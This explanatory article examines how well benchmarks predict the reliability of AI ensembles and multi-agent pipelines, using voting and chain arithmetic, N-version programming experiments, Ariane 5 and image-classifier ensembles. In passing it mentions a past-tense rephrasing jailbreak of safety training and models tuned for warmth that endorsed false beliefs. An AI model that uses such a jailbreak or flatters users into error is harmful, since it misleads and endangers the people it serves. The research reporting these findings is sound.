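# Do controlled benchmarks predict how robust model ensembles and multi-agent pipelines are in deployment?

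## What redundancy promises and what a test can predict

A model ensemble gives the same task to several AI models and combines their answers by a rule such as majority vote. A multi-agent pipeline divides a task among several AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions), which pass messages or results to one another. Developers build both partly for redundancy, so that if one component fails, the system can survive because another can do the same job. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from tests that are much simpler than real deployments.

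Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, includes both an ensemble and a pipeline. According to Microsoft, one setting of its research tool has agents running OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude work on the same question at the same time. The user gets both reports and a summary of where they agree and differ. This is an ensemble, although a person makes the final choice rather than a vote count. In another setting, GPT drafts the report and Claude reviews it before delivery, which Microsoft presents as a way to make the report more reliable. This is a very short pipeline. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a longer one, in which a personnel agent processes a new hire and coordinates with an IT agent that opens accounts and a finance agent that sets up pay.

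The point of using both GPT and Claude is that they come from different companies. But diversity, meaning differences between components, improves reliability only where it makes the components fail on different inputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, separately developed models may still share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways.

### The arithmetic of voting

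Suppose three models each get 10% of inputs wrong, and their errors are independent, meaning that one model's error on an input makes the others neither more nor less likely to get it wrong. A majority vote fails when at least two of the three are wrong. Exactly two are wrong on 2.7% of inputs (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and all three on 0.1%, so the vote fails on 2.8%. With five models, at least three must be wrong for the vote to fail, which happens on 0.9% of inputs. With seven, the vote fails on 0.3%. The error rate approaches zero as more models are added, so a developer could in principle reach any level of reliability by combining enough mediocre models.

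Now suppose 4 of the 10 percentage points in each model's error rate come from a shared cause, such as an ambiguous instruction that every model misreads in the same way, or a falsehood common in all their training data. On 4% of inputs, all the models fail together. On the other 96%, they err independently at a rate of 6.25%, which brings each model's total back to 10%. The majority of three now fails on about 5.1% of inputs, made up of the shared 4% and 1.1% from independent errors. With five models, the figure is 4.2%. Adding more models can't bring it below 4%, because every model is wrong on the shared inputs. Voting among three models still cuts the error rate to about half that of a single model, but further models add little.

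The exact figures depend on how one models the shared cause. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) assumes that on some inputs all models copy a single answer, right or wrong, and that on the rest each model errs independently at its full rate. It describes the dependence by a failure correlation, the degree to which models fail on the same inputs more often than chance. For models with 10% error and a correlation of 0.4, its formula gives a 5.7% error rate for three voters, with the same 4% floor.

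Anchan and Sen prove that measuring that correlation is not generally enough to determine the floor. With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.4, the floor can range from zero to about 18%, depending on how difficulty varies from input to input. At the upper end, a large panel does worse than any of its members. The correlation is not enough because, according to *Odds Law* (2026), the floor under a very large panel is the share of inputs on which the common influence makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Where the influence makes errors more likely but still leaves each voter more likely to be right, the majority converges on the truth as the panel grows, but slowly, as if the panel had fewer votes than members.

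These calculations can underestimate how often a vote produces the right answer, because they treat all wrong answers as if they were the same. On an open-ended question, the wrong answers may scatter, so the correct answer can win with less than half the votes. This helps less when the errors share a cause, since models that misread an instruction in the same way will tend to give the same wrong answer.

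The 4% is an assumption, but Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured something close to it. Chen gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 families of providers. On 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, every model was wrong. Any system that returns one of the members' answers could therefore score at most 94.8% on this set, whether it takes a vote or uses a router, a program that sends each question to the model predicted to do best. Because 17 is a small count, the 5.2% is uncertain, with a statistical interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. Comparing a panel's members two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. A standard statistical model that Chen fitted to all the pairwise correlations put the all-wrong rate at 2.3%, less than half of what Chen observed.

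### The arithmetic of a chain

A vote can come out right even when some members are wrong, but a chain of dependent steps fails if any step is wrong, unless something corrects the error along the way. If each step is right 95% of the time and no later step corrects a mistake, a ten-step chain succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10) and a twenty-step chain about 36%. For a ten-step chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

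This loss comes from the length of the task. A single agent that does all ten steps faces the same multiplication, so dividing the work among several agents matters only if it raises or lowers the accuracy of each step. According to Anchan and Sen, a lone agent becomes less accurate as the record of its earlier work grows, while a fresh agent starts from a short summary that may leave out something it needs. They measured both effects for one model on a bookkeeping task and calculated that a relay of agents, each doing five steps, should start to beat the lone agent at about ten steps. When they ran the relay at 20, 50 and 100 steps, it beat the lone agent each time, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the calculated one. The forecast was good, but they made it from controlled runs and tested it on other controlled runs of the same task.

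A checker that catches errors before the next step uses them changes the sum. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives the new success rate per step as

p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here p is the chance that a step is right before checking, c is the chance that the checker flags a wrong step, and r is the chance that the repair then works. The checker can also turn a right step into a wrong one, so f is the chance that it flags a right step, and b is the chance that the correction then makes that step wrong.

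Real checkers have so far been much less reliable than the name suggests. Dastidar evaluated a spreadsheet agent made by Leni, Dastidar's own company, and found that its checker flagged only 8 of 40 wrong workbooks, with no false alarms. The system repaired six of the eight. A checker of that quality at every step would raise the ten-step chain's success rate from 60% to about 65%. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that type commands into a computer and check their own results. On average, the agents detected 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they detected. Those rates would raise the chain's success rate to about 70%. Both studies tested checks on finished work rather than on single steps, so the 65% and 70% figures only indicate the rough size of the effect.

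They also leave out false alarms. If a checker with the rates Luo and colleagues found also flags one in ten correct steps, its benefit disappears entirely once its corrections spoil about one in six of the correct steps it flags.

At the other extreme, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyzes a chain with a perfect check after every step and unlimited fresh attempts. Such a chain never ends in error, and ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time take only about 10.5 model calls on average, with as many checks. So a chain of fallible steps can be very reliable, provided that a check reliably detects failed steps.

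But a checker may have the same blind spot as the agent it checks. Anchan and Sen therefore treat as catchable only the errors whose cause the checker does not share. A checker that catches 90% of errors and allows one retry, which is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, raises the ten-step chain's success rate to 93%. If the checker shares the cause of half the errors, the rate is 75%. Dastidar has some evidence of this effect. When the model that had written the spreadsheets also checked them, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two, but each arrangement was run only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Shared causes of error thus limit a pipeline with a checker for much the same reason that they limit a vote.

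It also tends to produce silent failures, which give no immediate sign of a problem. When the agents in Luo and colleagues' study checked a solution and found no fault, the solution was correct only 52% of the time.

### Three things a test might predict

The numbers above would be enough to design a system if the developer knew them for the inputs the system will receive. Usually, though, the developer has results from a controlled benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules run under conditions the experimenter sets. Deployment is use on real tasks, by real users or on real systems, under conditions nobody fixes in advance. The mix of inputs in deployment normally differs from the mix in the benchmark, which is called distribution shift. Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs, components or surroundings change or fail.

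*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats benchmarks as measuring instruments and points out that researchers draw more than one kind of inference from a score. The best understood is about performance on new inputs drawn at random from the same source as the test. Inputs in deployment seldom meet that condition, so how informative the score is there depends on its predictive validity, meaning how well a test result forecasts the outcome it stands in for. For AI systems, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) takes that outcome to be performance in real-world use.

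The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that tests before release often fail to predict behaviour in the real world, which it calls an "evaluation gap". This is fair as a general verdict, but a test can be right about one thing and wrong about another. It might predict how often the system will fail, which of several designs will do best, or what kinds of failure will occur. People who study drivers in simulators have long separated the first two. A simulator has absolute validity when it gives the same values as the road, and relative validity when it only gets the direction of differences right. For example, it can give the wrong speed for every driver and still show correctly which distraction slows drivers more. Each of the eight cases below, from programs written independently in the 1980s to agent teams now in service, gets a separate verdict on the failure rate, the ranking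 and the kinds of failure.

The voting example shows how all three forecasts can be wrong at once. The benchmark might contain only clear questions, so that the shared cause never arises, while 4% of deployment inputs are ambiguous and mislead all three models. The developer could instead use a single stronger model that handles the ambiguous inputs and gets 3% of inputs wrong in both settings.

| | Benchmark: clear inputs only | Use: 4% of inputs ambiguous |
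|---|---|---|
| Error of each of the three models | 6.25% | 10% |
| Error of their majority vote | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| Error of the single stronger model | 3% | 3% |
| Share of the vote's errors that are unanimous | 2% | 79% |

The members' error rate rises by a little over half, while the vote's error rate more than quadruples. Voting had removed most of the independent errors but cannot remove shared ones, so an ensemble can be more sensitive to this kind of shift than its members are. The ranking also reverses. In the benchmark, nearly every wrong verdict comes with a dissenting vote, which a developer could use as a signal to call in a person, but in deployment four out of five wrong verdicts are unanimous.

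With slightly different numbers, such as a single-model error rate of 6% in both settings, the benchmark would pick the right design but understate the vote's failure rate by a factor of more than four. Conversely, when designs have similar failure rates, a test can estimate each rate to within a few points and still be useless for ranking them. Dastidar's agent, for example, scored 75.2% on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of long assignments that require several tools. The interval around that score, 68.0% to 81.1%, includes the reported scores of two competing products, so Dastidar does not claim that the agent outperforms them.

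You also can't tell from a good benchmark score what kinds of failures to expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

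A developer can know how a system might fail without knowing how often it will. The same *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how researchers got past models' safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. This showed that the weakness exists, but not how often anyone would exploit it. Reid and colleagues identify six ways in which agent teams inside an organisation can fail, including errors that spread from agent to agent and "monoculture collapse", in which agents that run on similar models break down on the same inputs. The list helps a developer decide what to test for, but it doesn't include how often each failure occurs. Fault injection, the deliberate introduction of errors or breakdowns into a system, can show in detail what a team of agents does after one member goes wrong, but it can't show how often that would happen in deployment, because the experimenter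 sets the rate.

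## Independently written programs, by people and by language models

Engineers combined programs by vote long before anyone combined language models this way. In N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis and a colleague proposed in the late 1970s, several people or teams independently write programs from the same specification. Every program runs on each input, and the system acts on the majority's output. If the programmers make different mistakes, the vote should remove nearly all of them. Some advocates concluded that the individual programs would need less testing, and one suggestion was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists. Two-program systems were in service by the mid-1980s. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much.

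### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programmers working separately make errors independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote the same program in Pascal. All were graduate students or undergraduates in advanced classes. The program was the decision-making part of a simple anti-missile system. It reads up to 100 radar echoes, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it.

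Each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. These cases were different for each program because a common set might have filtered out mistakes that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values was wrong. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, so they estimated that a million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of operation.

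Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. The test of independence used these failure rates to calculate how often programs should fail together. If program *i* fails with probability pᵢ and the programs fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given input is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). The chance that exactly one fails can be calculated similarly. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that two or more fail together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives this expected rate as about 127 inputs in a million, compared with 1,255 observed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

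About half the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the specification required. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student handled an angle of zero but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them.

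### The objections and the 1990 reply

Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the result. They argued that students working without a prescribed method had not practised N-version programming properly, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. In their own study, six pairs of programmers wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Before acceptance, the team found only one pair of identical faults among 82.

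Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that identical faults were the wrong thing to count. A vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, whatever the reason, and in their own experiment faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code had sometimes caused such failures. The six-language study had not reported failure rates or tested whether the programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included Kelly had since done so with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and had also rejected the hypothesis of independent failures.

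Knight and Leveson kept their specification short, leaving out all advice on how to solve the problem, to give the programmers as much freedom as possible. The critics' specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms, which makes programs more alike. Using students was a weakness of all these experiments, but experience did not clearly protect against correlated failures. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

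Joseph raised a stronger objection, to the way Knight and Leveson counted failures. He pointed out that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of its programs make the same error. If the programs all disagree, the system can at least detect the failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when one is needed has failed too. Who is right depends on the application. The A310 could fly and land safely after its flap programs disagreed, so a detected failure there was far less serious than a wrong command.

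The reply settles the narrow question, since the critics had no data showing independence. It leaves open whether professional teams on a large project would do better or worse. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied, and they had never claimed that voting was useless. In their data, three programs voting together failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, against 0.07% for a single program, an improvement of about eighteen times. If the 27 programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, three voting together would have failed on about 0.0001% of inputs, an improvement of more than 600 times. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to choose voting but would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

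### The same specification, forty years later

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI agents that write, run and correct code. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which produced one program. Of these programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

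The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', and 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The main cause was a single geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from different companies' agents.

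The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. A vote among three programs would then fail on those inputs whenever at least two of the three come from the 18, which is true of 31% of all possible trios. The average trio would therefore fail 131 times per million inputs, which is what Ron and colleagues found.

A single program averaged 387 failures, so voting removed two thirds of them. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents. That seems a little generous, because one very bad program accounts for 10,469 of the failures, and without it the average for a single program falls to about 173. Much of the benefit of voting was protection against picking that program. This protection is useful, since the program had passed all 200 acceptance tests like the others, but a longer acceptance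 test would probably have caught it.

The 1986 experiment predicted the kinds of failure in the rerun well. Both groups made mistakes in geometry, and some of the agents' programs also went wrong in comparing angles at limited precision, almost exactly where four students' programs had. The experiment also correctly predicted that three programs voting together would fail less often on average than one, and its failure rate for a single program was within a factor of two of the rerun's. But it predicted the failure rate under voting poorly. Trios of student programs failed on about 40 inputs per million and trios of agent programs on 131, although the students' programs were individually worse. The comparison is rough because each team built its own input generator, but individual failure rates alone can't easily explain a gap in this direction.

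### Why authors who never met fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given an explanation that needs no copying and no common teacher. Imagine everyone who might have written a program from a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of these people whose programs would fail on it. This is the input's difficulty. Now pick two authors at random. On any particular input their programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that the system meets, this gives

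P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, so its square is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Since inputs nearly always differ in difficulty, programs written by people who have never met will normally fail together more often than chance.

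On about 0.04% of inputs, 18 of the agents' 48 programs failed, a difficulty of 37.5%, while difficulty on the rest was close to zero. Because difficulty was below one half even on the hard inputs, a large enough panel from the same population would outvote the mistake. Eckhardt and Lee had already described the error floor that *Odds Law* finds for large panels, which comes from inputs with a difficulty above one half. They also described cases in which seven programs do better than either five or twenty-one. For a population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, they calculated that getting below one failure in a billion would take five programs if failures were independent, but seventeen under their model. They had to make up the difficulties for this calculation because nobody had measured any.

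Both terms of the formula depend on how often each kind of input comes up, so they change when the mix of inputs changes between testing and real use, even if the programs stay the same. Suppose that programs fail on 1% of easy inputs and 50% of hard ones, and that hard inputs make up 2% of the test but 10% of real use.

| | Test: 2% hard | Use: 10% hard | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 2.0% | 5.9% | 3.0 times |
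| Both of a pair fail | 0.51% | 2.5% | 4.9 times |
| Both would fail if independent | 0.04% | 0.35% | 8.9 times |
| A majority of three fails | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.9 times |

About half of a single program's failures in the test come from easy inputs, and the rate of these failures hardly changes in use. But 98% of the failures shared by both programs in the pair come from hard inputs, which are five times as common in use. The pair's failure rate therefore rises faster than that of either program alone. Voting among three programs removes nearly half of a single program's errors in the test but only 15% of them in use, so a developer who bought three programs because of the test result would get much less benefit than expected.

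Measuring the failure correlation in the test doesn't solve the problem, because the correlation changes with the mix of inputs. In this example it rises from 0.24 to 0.39. The difficulty of each kind of input would carry over. A developer who knew that each program fails on 1% of easy inputs and 50% of hard ones, and who also knew the new mix, could calculate every figure in the right-hand columns. In practice, inputs aren't labelled as easy or hard, and the mix is often unknown until the system is running.

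In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point to industrial projects in which later operation confirmed reliability forecasts from tests, but those forecasts depended on test cases that were statistically like the cases in use. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. They found clear evidence that diverse programs offer some gain over a single version, but no agreement about its size.

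### Deliberate differences

Eckhardt and Lee's two authors come from the same population, so they find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to authors who deliberately use different methods. Each method, A or B, now has its own difficulty for each input, and the chance that both programs fail becomes

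P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance measures whether inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and the pair is then more reliable than it would be if the two failed independently. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* also derives this possibility for redundant systems more generally.

A change to the example above shows how this could happen. Each method again fails on 50% of the inputs that are hard for it and 1% of the others, but a different 2% of inputs are now hard for each method. Every program still fails 2.0% of the time. The pair fails together on 0.03% of inputs, compared with 0.51% when the same inputs were hard for both and 0.04% if their failures were independent.

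Finding methods with different weak points is difficult. Littlewood and Miller's theorem does not show how to do it, and an obvious difference between methods may not matter. Ron and colleagues varied the language, the agent and the model, and many pairs of programs that differed in all three still failed on exactly the same inputs. They conclude that such changes do not amount to a different method in Littlewood and Miller's sense.

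The same arithmetic applies to a pipeline in which one model writes code and another checks it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) replaces the two programs' difficulties with the chance that the writer introduces a flaw and the chance that the checker misses it. The covariance then determines how many more flaws get through than would be expected from the two separate error rates. Ghanem proposes estimating the covariance by comparing how often the checker misses the writer's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that someone else planted. This measurement would be useful to developers, but Ghanem reports no experiment, and the covariance would change with the mix of tasks, as the variance does.

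### Twelve models on 224 problems

Results from one specification are weak support for any general claim. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve each problem in five languages with three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination produced 900 programs per problem. They then discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, a screen similar to Knight and Leveson's acceptance test.

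They then scored each pair of the remaining programs by how many standard deviations their number of shared failures was above or below the number expected by chance. For example, if two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests at random, they share 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9 failed tests on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, the overlap is 2.1 above expectation, or 3 standard deviations, so the pair scores 3. Independent failures would give a score of zero on average, and a negative score means that the programs tend to fail on different tests.

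The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more aligned when conditions are harder. They are probably right, but the effect is smaller than the difference between the scores suggests. The score is the ordinary correlation coefficient multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so it grows with the number of tests even when the correlation stays the same. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge cases. Dividing the scores by √(T − 1) gives correlations of roughly 0.68 for ordinary tests and 0.77 for edge cases, so the correlation was already high on ordinary tests and modestly higher on edge cases.

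A high score also doesn't show that the models share a weakness that human programmers would lack. The random baseline treats all tests of the same kind as equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee argue that unequal difficulty alone produces overlap. The cause matters to someone who hopes to reduce the overlap by adding a different model, but not to someone who only wants to know whether a vote will work.

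Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority votes and calculated how much of the gain expected from independent failures the votes achieved. With five programs, the share was 0.44 overall, and 0.24 when all five came from the same model. Mixing languages raised it from 0.37 to 0.44, while mixing prompt styles made almost no difference. The pair of models with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.69. So within this set of problems, measured correlation was a good guide to which models to combine.

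The absolute gain was small. Reliability, meaning the share of cases in which every test of a problem comes out right, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The paper does not explain why the figure for one program is 0.88 when only about 68% of the programs that survived the first filter passed every test. No combination did better than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone and 0.97 when paired with the strongest partner, so a developer choosing from these designs would do best to use GPT-OSS alone.

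The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Knight and Leveson, by contrast, had found different faults that caused programs to fail on the same inputs. So a list of faults found in testing is a poor substitute for data on which inputs make the programs fail together.

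How much of this would hold outside the study depends heavily on its choice of problems. The researchers started with 1,651 and excluded 824 as too hard and 342 as too easy, based on how an earlier collection of model-written programs had performed. They dropped most of the rest because the reference solutions were short. Excluding problems by difficulty made sense, because problems that everyone or nobody solves reveal little about differences between programs. But it removes both ends of the range of difficulty, and joint failure depends on the variance of difficulty.

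The selection excluded easy problems, where a vote has little to correct, and hard ones, where most programs are wrong and a vote doesn't help or makes the result worse. The 224 selected problems are in the middle range, where voting helps most. If voting gained three percentage points on those problems and nothing on the others, the gain over the original collection would be about 0.4 of a point. The original collection also has a wider range of difficulty, so an estimate of joint failure from the selected problems would probably be too low. Neither 0.88 nor 0.91 is therefore a forecast of reliability on any real workload. The finding that different models help more than different prompts is more likely to hold on real workloads, because both were tested on the same problems, although a workload with many very hard tasks could weaken that too.

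Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence, because their specifications are precise, whereas ambiguity in real projects could mislead every model at once. This is plausible but untested. However, contest problems tend to depend on a single trick, which could make failures more concentrated than in ordinary software.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, shows how redundancy can fail when the components have no diversity and the inputs change. The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measure its position and motion. One was active and the other was a running backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the units had identical hardware and software.

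The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a routine that aligned the unit before launch and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 4 needed this so that a late hold in the countdown would not force a long realignment. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share software. During flight, the routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. The value never came near that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit about 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began.

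The backup unit failed first, when its computer detected the error and shut down as the specification required. The active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later, so there was no working unit to switch to. The active unit also sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up within seconds.

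The designers had planned for random hardware faults. If one unit breaks down by chance, an identical unit will very probably still work, so it makes sense to shut down the broken one. But identical programs fail on identical inputs, so a backup running the same program doesn't reduce the chance of failure from a software fault.

The software had flown on Ariane 4 without such a failure, which amounted to a long test under real conditions, but none of those flights followed an Ariane 5 trajectory. An input that was certain to stop the software, and had never occurred on Ariane 4, occurred on Ariane 5's first flight. The engineers ran many simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 they decided to replace the real units in them with software models, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The supplier never tested a unit on the Ariane 5 trajectory. The Inquiry Board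 concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

It is less clear whether a second, independently written program would have saved the rocket. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error but protected only four, to limit the load on the computer. Another team might have protected the variable that caused the failure, or switched off the alignment routine at lift-off. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so a second team given the same requirements could not have learned from them how large the value would become.

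## Ensembles of image classifiers on unfamiliar images

Earlier research on how ensembles handle changed inputs studied image classifiers most thoroughly. These are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "truck". Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tested hundreds of them on ordinary test images and then on images that were distorted or came from another source. The networks were far simpler than today's language models, so these results are historical background, but studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm some of them and revise others.

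### How a deep ensemble works

A deep ensemble combines several copies of one network design. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) explains that each copy is trained separately on the whole training set. Each copy starts from different random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and trains on the images in different random batches. Many settings of the weights fit the training images about equally well, and separate runs end at different ones, so the copies make somewhat different mistakes.

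For each image x, every copy gives a probability to each class y, and the ensemble takes the average over its M members:

p(y | x) = (1/M) × [p₁(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)]

Averaging the members' probabilities can give a different answer from a majority vote. If one member gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and two others give it 0.4, with "cat" as the only alternative, the vote goes to "cat" but the average favours "dog" at 0.57. In the 2017 experiments by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues that made the method popular, an ensemble of five clearly outperformed a single model, and going beyond ten added little.

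In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the members all come from one population, the possible training runs of a single design. An image that is hard for one member will usually be hard for the others.

### Distorted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested ensembles of ten networks on the standard image collections CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths each, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set.

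Every method tested lost accuracy as the distortions grew stronger, but the ensembles stayed the most accurate. They were also better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. A classifier that is 90% confident on a group of images but right on only 70% of them is off by 20 percentage points. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the average gap across the 80 versions, in percentage points. A quarter of the versions had a gap larger than the upper quartile.

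| | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Single network, confidence rescaled | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

The second row shows a common fix, in which the developer scales the network's confidence up or down until it fits a set of ordinary images. This worked well on ordinary images and mild distortions but much less well on strong distortions, so calibration on ordinary images poorly predicted calibration under strong distortion. Dropout, which averages many passes through one network with random parts switched off, roughly matched the ensemble on a typical CIFAR-10 distortion but did worse than the ensemble on harder ones.

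Networks tend to be overconfident on distorted images, and averaging their predictions helps narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. The ensemble's confidence in its top answer can never exceed the average confidence of its members in theirs, and its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. If the members are already well calibrated, though, averaging can make the ensemble underconfident. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites work by Rahaman and Thiery showing that deep ensembles are not always better calibrated than their members.

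The methods ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with ensembles first, but a simpler benchmark would have misled a developer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best method under strong shifts was stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight. It was the least accurate method on the unshifted digits, and Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet.

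In recent experiments, deep ensembles were more accurate than the methods they were compared with but still misclassified many distorted images. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble was the most accurate of four methods on both ordinary and distorted CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy fell from 95.2% on ordinary images to 57.5% at the strongest distortion, so its error rate rose almost ninefold. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) reports a similar fall in accuracy on ImageNet, from 73.1% at the mildest distortion to 36.0% at the most severe. The deep ensemble again had the best average accuracy.

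### Accuracy on the line

These studies compared a handful of methods. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models to find out how accuracy on ordinary test images relates to accuracy on new ones. For many pairs of image sets, they found that nearly all models fall on one line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new images) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on ordinary images) + b

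The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. It also stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 98% to 99% is a larger change on the probit scale than going from 50% to 51%. The slope a and intercept b depend on the two image sets.

One of the new sets, ImageNetV2, was built by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309 for it. A network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet has a probit of 0.842, for which the formula predicts a probit of 0.487 on the new images, or 68.7% accuracy. For a network with 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the predicted accuracy is 57.4%. The ImageNet test therefore understates both networks' error rates by more than ten points but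 ranks the two correctly. A linear fit accounted for 99.6% of the variation in probit-scaled accuracy across 219 models on ImageNetV2, and 98.4% across 162 models on satellite images taken in later years than the training images.

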